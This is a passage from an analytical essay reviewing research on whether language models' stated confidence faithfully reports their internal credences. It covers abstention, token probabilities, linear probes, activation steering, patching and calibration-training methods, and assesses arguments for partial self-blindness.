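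Gemma normally declined about 28% of the questions. It declined 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence and 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7% in the first case and 59.2% in the second, as one would expect if it was less sure of the extra answers it gave in the first case.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability between declining and the answers, and 26% from changing how confidence translated into a choice. They conclude that steering worked mainly by changing confidence. The 67% figure only weakly supports this. Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than every answer. Moving probability from the answers to declining is therefore almost the same as making the model decline.

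The researchers also used the margin between answering and declining to find the direction. The direction may therefore include a general reluctance to answer as well as doubt about the particular answer. The experiment shows that an internal state controls whether Gemma declines, but it shows less clearly that this state represents the chance that its answer is right.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if they were more than $T$% confident, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for help. The researchers varied $T$ from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. For GPT-4o, they found that the threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer or decline was approximately

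$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

with $C$ now in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly, and whose confidence was $C$, would have $T_{50} = C$. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o's value was only about 46%, so it often declined when the instruction told it to answer. The values at the same confidence were about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek appears to follow instructions almost perfectly by this measure, but its choices were the least consistent. It would still answer about 27% of the time with a threshold 39 points above its $T_{50}$. With the original wording, Gemma rarely declined to answer unless the threshold was very high, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

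The first-phase token probability still predicted choices in this phase, and in GPT-4o its effect was about as large as the threshold's. Stated confidence again improved the predictions in every model, though only barely in DeepSeek.

Both signals may come from a common source. Linear probes of Gemma's internal activity just before it answered accounted for 58% of the variance in the corrected token probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The activity also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, even after the researchers controlled for both signals (an AUROC of 0.77). They conclude that the two signals are lossy readouts of a richer internal state. This fits the idea that a credence would have to be a state of the network that exists before the output probabilities. But the activity consists of thousands of numbers, so we would expect it to contain more information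 than either signal. The result doesn't show that any single state in it is the credence.

### Committing to an answer

In a later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether each signal better predicts what the model chooses to do or whether its answer is correct. Models answered a question and rated their confidence in the answer in separate steps. In a third step, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose either to commit, by showing the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain, by saying "I don't know". The prompt for this step didn't include the stated confidence, so the rating itself couldn't have influenced the choice.

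The main measure is the difference between two AUROCs, which Kumaran calls the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term measures how well a signal separates the answers the model commits to from those it abstains on, and the second is the usual AUROC for the same signal. Four models answered questions from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro without reasoning first, which gave eight combinations of model and question set. The median gap was +0.13 for confidence stated on a scale of ten phrases. It was +0.20 on a scale from 0 to 100, excluding one combination in which the model almost always wrote "100". For corrected token probabilities, the median was +0.018, and the gap was not reliably above zero.

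These are the AUROCs behind the gaps on SimpleQA:

| Model | Phrases: correctness | Phrases: abstention | Number: correctness | Number: abstention | Token: correctness | Token: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

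Stated confidence and token probability predict what the model will do about equally well, with a median AUROC for abstention over all eight combinations of 0.74 for the phrases and 0.72 for token probability. Stated confidence is a much better predictor in some combinations, such as Qwen's numbers. The two signals differ mainly in how well they predict correctness, where the medians are 0.60 for the phrases and 0.72 for token probability.

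We would also expect a positive gap from an ordinary credence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent gives 100 answers at each of four confidence levels, 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%, and commits to an answer only if its confidence is above 70%. Its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But some of the answers at 85% are wrong and some of those at 55% are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.65. The gap is therefore +0.35, even though the agent is perfectly calibrated.

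### What is left after removing the token signal

Kumaran recognises this problem and compares two explanations of the gap. The first is that stated confidence is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model abstains when the estimate is low. The second is that stated confidence also contains a component that affects whether the model answers or abstains but is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

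To decide between them, Kumaran used the corrected token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer. Kumaran then used a linear regression to predict stated confidence from this probability, and kept only the remainder, the part the regression couldn't predict. If a model usually states 80% at a given token probability but states 90% for one answer, the remainder is +10 points.

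For the scale of phrases, the part of stated confidence that token probability couldn't predict still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is no better than chance. In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability that stated confidence couldn't predict had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. Each signal thus appears to add information about whether the model commits to an answer, but only token probability appears to add information about whether the answer is correct.

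Kumaran argues that this favours the second explanation, because the first predicts that the remainder is pure noise, unrelated to either outcome. That prediction follows if the noise enters only when the model writes its rating. But if the model's decision depends on the same noisy estimate as its rating, the noise will affect both. An estimate that happens to be too low will produce a low rating and an abstention, even when the answer is right.

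People's mistaken credences work the same way. A man who is too sure of his answers about geography will state high confidence in them and bet on them, so his excess confidence will predict his bets but not whether he is right. The result therefore shows that stated confidence and the decision share something that doesn't track the truth, but not whether this is a separate readiness to commit or an error in the model's credence.

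The prompts may also have favored stated confidence over token probabilities. The model rated its confidence and made its decision in response to similar prompts, which both showed it the question and its "previous answer". The token probabilities came from a different task, in which the model had to pick an answer. The rating and the decision could therefore be related partly because of how the model reacts to seeing an answer presented that way.

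### Reasoning models and steering in Gemma 4

The gap also appears in models that reason before they answer. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode on four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard questions written by experts. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. For example, GPT-oss-120B's stated confidence on MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for abstention.

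The contrast between stated confidence and token probability is less clear in these models. Token probabilities were available in only seven combinations, and stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of them. Because the answer's token probability comes after the reasoning, it may be a poor measure of how strong the evidence was. This weakens any argument that treats the token probability as the accurate inner state and the stated number as a bad report of it, at least for this kind of model, which is now standard.

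Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4, run without reasoning, at the token just after its answer and before the prompt that offered it a chance to abstain. A linear probe on this activity predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the AUROC was 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness.

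The activity after the answer thus contains a lot of information about what the model will do. But comparing 0.94 with 0.66 is a little unfair to the model, because any agent's inner states should predict its own choices better than they predict the truth. The model's later decision depends only on its own workings and the text it reads, while whether its answer is correct depends on facts it may never have learned.

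In a final, causal test, Kumaran took the difference in Gemma 4's activity between answers with high and low stated confidence, and did the same for token probability. The two resulting directions partly overlapped (a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the same direction), so Kumaran removed the shared part from each. Pushing the activity towards low confidence along the direction specific to stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only 15% of questions to begin with.

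The direction specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained. The test therefore supports the claim that something linked to stated confidence helps guide the decision, but not that it is the only guide or the main one. The test also covers only one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

### A true report of a bad credence?

Kumaran describes stated confidence as a partial self-report of how ready the model is to commit. This suggests an argument against self-blindness:

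1. A model's credence in an answer is the state that governs whether it commits to the answer.
2. Stated confidence reflects that state.
3. So stated confidence is a faithful report of the model's credence, even when it is a poor guide to the truth.

If the argument works, the model's reports are miscalibrated but faithful, like those of someone who is 95% sure of most of their answers, says so, acts accordingly and is often wrong.

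The opposite conclusion follows if a credence is instead the state that best tracks the evidence. Suppose a wine taster has a quick sense of recognition that is usually strong when a guess is right and weak when it is wrong, but the taster's stated confidence and willingness to name the wine depend mostly on how famous it is. If credence is whatever guides the taster's choices, the taster reports it correctly and is just a poor judge of wine. If credence is the sense of recognition, the taster has good credences but misreports them, which is much closer to self-blindness.

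Neither description fits the models well. In the example, the sense of recognition has no influence on what the taster does. In the models, token probability predicts choices about as well as stated confidence does, and steering along the token-probability direction changes those choices. The first premise therefore doesn't favour stated confidence. If a state counts as a credence because it guides choice, the state behind the token probability qualifies about as well as stated confidence does, and in models that answer without reasoning it also tracks the truth better. Stated confidence would then be a report of only part of what guides the model.

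The answer also varies between models and between ways of asking. In Qwen 3, the stated number predicted abstention on SimpleQA far better than token probability did, so it could be a fairly faithful report of whatever governs the decision. In GPT-4o, the number predicted abstention as well as token probability did, but the phrases did worse. GPT-4o therefore seems to have less access to the state that guides it when judged by its phrases than when judged by its numbers. This resembles partial self-blindness that depends on how the model reports its confidence, although the phrases may simply be a coarser scale.

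### Readiness to commit also depends on the stakes

The first premise faces another objection. Whether an agent should commit to an answer depends on how bad it would be to be wrong as well as on how likely the answer is to be right. If a right answer gains $G$, a wrong one loses $L$ and abstaining does neither, committing pays when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

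If a right answer gains as much as an error loses, an agent should commit to an answer only when its credence is above 50%. If an error loses nine times as much as a right answer gains, the threshold rises to 90%. A doctor who is 80% sure of a drug's dose might give it in a quiz but refuse to write it on a prescription. The doctor's credence is the same in both cases, so readiness to commit isn't a credence, and a report of readiness could be wrong if taken as a report of credence.

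This objection is right about the size of the number, but it does less to explain the gaps in AUROC. If the stakes are the same for every question, they shift the agent's threshold for committing to an answer but don't change which answers it is more ready to commit to, so the AUROC for correctness stays the same. The objection could explain why stated confidence ranks right and wrong answers so badly only if the model treated errors on some trivia questions as much more serious than errors on others, which seems unlikely.

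The prompts strongly affect how often models abstain. Kumaran's standard prompt told the model to be very careful and that some questions had no correct option. Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, though the answers and the earlier measures of confidence were the same. A model that believed the warning would have had reason to lower its credence in its answer, so the difference may not be due to stakes alone. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar warning, so their estimates of when a model prefers to decline could reflect doubt about the questions as well as caution.

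*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) provides a cleaner test by changing only the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% to 99% over that range. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their decisions to answer changed significantly.

The models' stated confidence correctly stayed the same when the penalty rose, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. This is some evidence that the number isn't simply a measure of readiness to commit under the current stakes. But the models' decisions about whether to answer should have changed, and they didn't. That is a problem for any argument from functional role, because a credence is supposed to guide choice together with what the agent has to gain or lose. If the penalty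 makes no difference, the model may be following a habit of answering some kinds of question and not others.

The models in the fourth phase of the earlier experiment responded to their instructions, though imperfectly. Kumaran and colleagues told these models the threshold, whereas a model that knows only the penalty has to work it out. Smolin and Wilder's most capable model also came close to the thresholds it was given, so the failure may not extend to the strongest systems.

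Another approach is to fix the stakes and look at errors of both kinds. In a game from *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, a model first sees how well a teammate does on similar questions. It then either answers a question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get the team as many right answers as possible. A model that can use its own confidence should pass a question to the teammate when the teammate is more likely to get it right. The model doesn't have to report anything about itself.

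For most of the models, choosing to answer a question correlated significantly with having answered it correctly in an earlier test. No model's correlation exceeded 0.32, however, and surface cues such as question length may explain some of it. Some models passed on too many questions and others too few. They may still have had access to their confidence, since a model can rank its answers well but set its threshold for answering too high or too low.

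The game doesn't show whether token probability or stated confidence is closer to the signal the models used. Researchers could look for an internal state that stays the same when the penalty for an error rises, even as the model answers fewer questions. Steering that state should also change the model's choices. A state that met both conditions would be a good candidate for the model's credence, and researchers could then check how closely stated confidence tracks it.

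## Where the stated number comes from, and whether training can repair it

When a model says it is 90% confident, that number is a report on the model's internal state only if such a state helped produce it. In the few open models that researchers have examined closely, stated confidence does depend on an internal evaluation of the answer. But this evaluation isn't a copy of the answer's token probability, and other patterns of activity in the network may predict correctness better. Training can make the stated number far more accurate, but that alone doesn't show that the model has gained access to its own degree of belief.

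### A confidence signal that forms before the request

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could evaluate each answer automatically and retrieve the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two accounts on Gemma 3 27B with questions from TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten confidence levels, and finally the word "Confidence" with a colon. The model gave its rating immediately after the colon.

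The order matters because the network's activity at each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The activity at the line break therefore can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If that activity already contains a signal that affects the rating, the model computes some of what it uses for the rating before the request.

Kumaran and colleagues first tried steering the model along a direction derived from 25 answers it had rated very high and 25 it had rated very low. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction wasn't simply the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding it to the activity at the line break raised the model's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. This effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 layers. Steering at the final colon had its largest effect later, in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the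 token just after the line break had no effect.

They then used patching, which means disrupting a computation and restoring one piece of it. They replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so the network could no longer process the actual answer, and the ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activity at the line break, in layer 25 only, brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token brought back none.

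The activity at the line break might still have represented the answer's content rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers swapped this activity between questions. Replacing a high-rated question's activity with that of a low-rated question lowered its rating, and the reverse swap raised a low one. These shifts were much larger than the changes caused by control swaps between questions with similar ratings.

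Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon's access to the line break changed the digit in up to 21% of cases. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break's access to the answer also changed the digit in about 20% of cases, but in earlier layers. So the information seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon.

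Kumaran and colleagues call this the dominant pathway, though not the only one. Their results with the longer prompt make even "dominant" uncertain. In that test, 70% of the ratings changed when they stopped all later tokens from drawing on the answer, and 40% still changed when they let only the line break draw on it. Tokens after the line break therefore seem to use the answer directly too, and some of the evaluation may happen after the request.

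The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It appeared in part in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Restoring the activity at the line break in Magistral brought back some confidence, but replacing it with an average did no damage, probably because the written reasoning contained much of the same information.

The experiments don't show that the model remembers how it produced the answer. It read the answer in a new prompt and couldn't tell whether the answer was its own, as in Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false test.

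### What the signal contains

Neuroscientists distinguish two accounts of confidence in people and animals. On a first-order account, confidence is the strength of the signal that produced the choice. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the choice afterwards, which is how someone can sense a mistake just after making it. If the first-order account holds for a language model, its stated confidence should follow the token probabilities of its answer.

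Gemma's confidence ratings mostly didn't come from its answers' token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues took six measures of the answer's token log probabilities: the average, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained only 10% of the variance in the ratings, and the model's activity at the line break explained a further 38%. Ratings that the model had given the same answers under another prompt explained 40%, so the ratings weren't just too erratic to predict.

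The researchers also intervened at the token just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and averaging there had no effect on the rating, so the later evaluation doesn't seem to retrieve anything from the state that produced the first token.

If token probabilities are the model's credences, these results support partial self-blindness, since the stated number barely depends on those probabilities. If the credence is the state at the line break, the number looks more like a genuine report. The 10% figure may also understate the connection, because the token probabilities of the free-form answers partly reflected the choice of wording and the analysis could detect only linear relationships.

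Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than average log probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), although Kumaran and colleagues describe the signal behind it as a richer evaluation than token probability. The extra information could include things unrelated to whether an answer is correct, such as the model's readiness to commit to an answer, which stated confidence also predicts.

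### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, draw a less favourable conclusion from three smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In one prompt, they asked a model only to solve a problem. In another, they asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem, but not to attempt it. For both, they recorded the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

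They trained one linear probe on the model's activity from the solving prompt to predict how often it got each question right over 50 attempts. They trained a second on its activity from the rating prompt to predict the number it would state. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

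A linear probe gives each number in the activity a weight, and these weights define a direction. The cosine between two directions is 0 when they are at right angles. In the base version of Qwen, the cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would be about as close to a right angle. Miao and Ungar conclude that the network contains a good estimate of its own accuracy but does not use it when it states a number.

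Directions at right angles can still carry related signals. Suppose two units in a network have a correlation of 0.9. If one probe reads only the first unit and another reads only the second, the probes have a cosine of 0, but their outputs correlate at 0.9. Miao and Ungar partly rule this out by comparing groups of directions instead of single ones. The best-matched combinations correlated at 0.40 or less. Removing ten confidence directions reduced the variance explained by the accuracy probe by between 4% and 28%, which suggests a limited overlap.

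A bigger difficulty is that the two probes came from different prompts. The network is about to begin a solution at the end of one prompt and to produce a number at the end of the other, so it could represent the same estimate differently in each. Miao and Ungar also compared the two directions within the rating prompt, using differences between group averages, and the cosine reached 0.26. This suggests weak agreement between accuracy and stated confidence rather than complete independence.

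The cosine fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activity before the model had written any reasoning, so working through a solution can't have caused the drop. Asking for both evidently changed how the network prepared its response.

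Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number. For each question, a program took the probe's estimate, calculated how strongly to steer the model to state roughly that figure, and steered it by that amount. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

This is a useful repair, but the program, not the model, connects the estimate to the number. The steering direction may also partly reflect an instruction to sound unsure. To obtain the direction, Miao and Ungar added notes to the prompt, one of which told the model to assume it was probably wrong unless the problem was trivial. These notes were the main difference between the high and low ratings of the same question, although Miao and Ungar say that comparing those ratings controls for the framing of the prompt.

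The accurate signal in this study was an estimate that the researchers extracted with a probe, not the token probability of the answer. The token probability had an ECE between 0.684 and 0.750 and was much worse calibrated than stated confidence.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies seem to disagree about whether stated confidence reflects an inner evaluation, but they measured different things.

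| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B, tuned | Qwen 2.5 7B, base |
| Point of measurement | After the answer | Before the model writes anything |
| Subject of the rating | A particular answer | The chance of solving the problem |
| Standard of comparison | Token probabilities of the answer | Success rate over 50 attempts |

Both could be right. A model might evaluate its answer automatically and later state the result. The number would then be a report on an inner state, even if some other pattern in the model's activity predicted accuracy better.

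The remaining dispute is whether the better-informed pattern affects the rating at all. Neither study steered the network along its accuracy direction to see whether the rating changed. Doing this in one model, with one prompt and after the model has answered, would test the claim of a readout failure much more directly than measuring the angle between two probes.

### What a probe can and can't show

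A probe has also proved better calibrated than a model's stated probabilities in forecasting. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles. They trained a probe on its internal activity to predict whether each forecast would turn out right. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

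The model's stated probabilities ranked its forecasts as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.758 compared with 0.756, and the fault was mainly in their scale. This counts against the title's suggestion that the model has knowledge it doesn't express. The comparison of ECEs is also uneven, because the probe learned its scale from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, and the researchers didn't correct the stated probabilities in the same way.

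Two general-purpose models fit the title better. In GLM-4.5-Air, the AUROC was 0.783 for a probe and 0.691 for stated probability. The probe still led by 0.110 after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning had already revealed the probability. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.055 after a similar check, and its interval included zero.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed articles from the forecaster's prompt, or inserted a misleading one, and found a rank correlation of 0.57 between the changes in the probe's estimate and the changes in the stated probability. In 107 of the 460 removals that clearly changed the forecast, the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated samples. In those cases the stated number reflected the removed article's influence, but the reasoning didn't. This is some evidence that the number depends on the same internal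 changes as the probe's estimate, although both could just be responding to the new prompt separately.

A larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster stated nearly the same confidence when it had to answer without reasoning (rank correlation of 0.90 across questions). The stated number therefore seems to come largely from the model's first processing of the evidence rather than from its written reasoning.

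A model may be unable to use what a probe finds in it, however well the probe performs. Similarly, a blood test can measure a person's iron level, but the person can't feel it. Researchers train a probe on answers they have already marked, and it can combine thousands of numbers in whatever way best predicts those marks. The rest of the network may never combine them that way.

Kumaran and colleagues found a clear example in Gemma. Probes could detect information about correctness and stated confidence at the token after the line break, but steering there had no effect on the rating. In these tests, the rating didn't appear to depend on the information at that token.

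A successful probe may have detected a credence, a record of how hard the question looks, or scattered clues that only the probe combines. Its success therefore doesn't establish that the model has a credence it can't report.

### Teaching a model to state better numbers

Most training methods for stated confidence use the Brier score as a penalty. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$. The average penalty is

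$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating "70%" costs 0.210 on average and stating "95%" costs 0.273. Nobody has to tell the model the correct probability, because right and wrong outcomes over many questions are enough.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply this penalty to the probabilities of the confidence tokens themselves. If the network gives the token for $i$% a probability $q_i$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

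$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The best policy is provably to put all the probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. Training took 2,000 examples and about four minutes on four graphics processors. It also improved the ranking of answers when the model had to say "high", "medium" or "low", although the training had used only percentages, so the model had learned more than a habit of writing particular numbers.

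Reinforcement learning can use the same penalty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues proposed adding it to the usual reward for a right answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the resulting reward as

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

whose average value works out as $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it also gains by raising that chance.

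Wang and colleagues found that a model's existing habits in stating confidence hinder this training. Beforehand, three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the responses it produces, so a model that almost never writes "40%" has few chances to learn that "40%" would have received a higher reward. In one run with Qwen3 8B, the ECE fell during training but the AUROC didn't rise.

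They therefore add a stage of supervised training first, called CalibSFT. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the response is correct, or 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the success rate is 60%, so correct responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones a target of 30%. The training data include equal numbers of responses at each target. The model learns to copy the confidence from every response but the reasoning only from correct ones.

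The table gives results for both approaches. ConfTuner's training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, while Wang and colleagues used math questions.

| Training and model | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | Same kind as in training | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | Other kinds | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
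| Calibration reward, Qwen3 8B | Same kind as in training | 0.344 | 0.145 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Calibration reward, Qwen3 8B | Other kinds | 0.469 | 0.312 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT alone, Qwen3 8B | Same kind as in training | 0.344 | 0.142 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| CalibSFT alone, Qwen3 8B | Other kinds | 0.469 | 0.255 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then reward, Qwen3 8B | Same kind as in training | 0.344 | 0.086 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
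| CalibSFT, then reward, Qwen3 8B | Other kinds | 0.469 | 0.182 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Every method lowers the ECE, but for Qwen the AUROC improves less on unfamiliar kinds of question, and it gets worse after CalibSFT alone. A model can learn to state lower numbers in general without getting better at recognising its own mistakes.

### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently it answered a question. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli preregistered the plan, including a rule to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct.

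The registered experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The rule had excluded almost all the questions with low targets, so the model could do well in training by writing "95%" every time.

Cacioli then dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC on new TriviaQA questions rose to 0.774. A measure of how spread out the model's token probabilities were at the start of its answer scored 0.701, and a control model trained with the same confidence targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501.

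The rescued model almost always stated one of two confidence levels instead of using a graded scale. It wrote "5%" for 494 of the 1,000 test questions, where 22% of its answers were right, and "95%" for 498, where 77% were right. Accuracy was 49.7%, again lower than before training, perhaps because the training examples now included wrong answers. On MMLU, which the training hadn't covered, the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli presents the rescue as exploratory because it wasn't part of the registered plan.

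The shuffled control rules out practice with the format as a sufficient explanation, but it doesn't show what the successful model had learned to detect. Shuffling the targets breaks their link to both the model's own uncertainty and any visible feature of the questions, such as an obscure name. Cacioli warns that the model may have learned to recognise features of questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

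### Access, a new ability or knowledge from outside

Successful training could mean that the model now reports a state it already had, that the training created a new state to report, or that the model learned which questions it tends to get wrong, as an observer might. Suppose a student feels equally sure of all her answers. After seeing many marked exams, she learns that she does badly on questions about treaties and starts to say "40%" for those. Her statements improve, but they rest on the kind of evidence Shoemaker allowed a self-blind person to use.

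Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* that their training improved access to a state the model already had. Their reward is algebraically the same as the one Wang and colleagues attribute to Damani and colleagues. Training with it reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. The trained model had a Brier score of 0.166, better than the roughly 0.230 it would have had if it had just learned to write "36%" every time.

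Guo and colleagues then compared the network before and after training, at the token giving the confidence. The overall geometry of its activity hardly changed in any layer, and the changes in its token probabilities were concentrated on the digit itself. They infer that the network already contained a weak confidence signal, which training sharpened.

They trained another version to write a warning marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. This changed activity in the later layers much more than training the stated number did, which they take as a sign that the model had to build a new internal state. The contrast is suggestive, but a measure of overall geometry can miss a change in a few directions that strongly affect one output. And if the network already represented how obscure a question was, training could have connected that to the stated number with just as little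 change. The small change is therefore compatible with either learning from outside or better access.

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can work without any access to the answering model's internal states. They trained a Llama model to rate answers that GPT-4o had written. Averaged over five datasets, its ratings had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. Llama can't read GPT-4o's internal states, so it must have relied on the questions, the answers and whatever it knew about the subject.

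Most of the gain in AUROC came from one dataset, StrategyQA, where it rose from 0.524 to 0.649. The two models scored similarly on the other four. Still, a different model with some training did at least as well as the original model without it. Any claim that training has given a model access to its own credence should therefore include a comparison with a different model given the same training, ideally a closely related one.

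CalibSFT's targets are harder to learn without introspection, because they differ between right and wrong responses to the same question. A model that can judge only a question's difficulty can't tell these responses apart. But a model could learn to spot bad reasoning or an implausible answer in the text, as a reader would, so success wouldn't show that it was introspecting either.

If training creates the state that the model then reports, accurate reports after training are little evidence about whether the model was self-blind before. Someone who learns to taste the difference between two wines had no earlier judgement to be blind to. To find evidence of earlier self-blindness, researchers would need to identify the state before training, show that it already influenced what the model did, and show that the trained reports now depend on it.

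Another helpful test would change what a model knows while keeping the questions the same. Researchers could first train a model to state its confidence, then teach it the answers to half of a set of equally obscure questions, without further training in stating confidence. If its stated confidence rose only for the questions whose answers it had learned, the stated number would have to depend on what the model now knew, not just on a fixed impression of which questions are hard.

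## The case for partial self-blindness, premise by premise

The argument that a language model is partly self-blind has its best chance with a tuned model that answers without reasoning first. In several tests of such models, token probabilities ranked right and wrong answers better than stated confidence did. For a model of this kind, the argument runs:

1. The model has credences in its answers.
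2. Its token probabilities show roughly what those credences are.
3. When it states a confidence, it is making a sincere judgment about those credences.
4. The statements differ from the credences by more than a change of scale.
5. The model has the concept of confidence and is rational enough to meet Shoemaker's definition.
6. The best explanation of the difference is that the model lacks first-person access to its credences.
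7. So the model is partly self-blind.

### How well the evidence supports the premises

The claim with the strongest support is that models' stated confidence and token probabilities differ by more than scale. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, the two ranked the answers quite differently, though this may be partly because the stated confidence was coarse.

Models also seem to have the concept of confidence. Most use hedging phrases in a roughly consistent order of strength, and some can imperfectly follow an instruction to answer only above a given level of confidence. It is less clear that they are rational enough. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, models answered about as readily when the penalty for an error was a thousand times higher.

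The strongest models plausibly have credences, because Smolin and Wilder could predict their answers and decisions about a case quite well from a single number. But the best models' stated probabilities were nearly as good a predictor as all their other answers together. The best evidence that models have credences therefore counts somewhat against the claim that token probabilities reveal them. That claim was already weak, because none of the formulas that Keeling and Street considered turns token probabilities into credences, and tuning rewards a model for its best guess rather than for accurate probabilities.

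The claim about sincerity is also weak. Researchers usually ask how likely an answer is to be correct, and a model can reply honestly without making any judgment about itself. In some experiments the model couldn't tell that the answer was its own.

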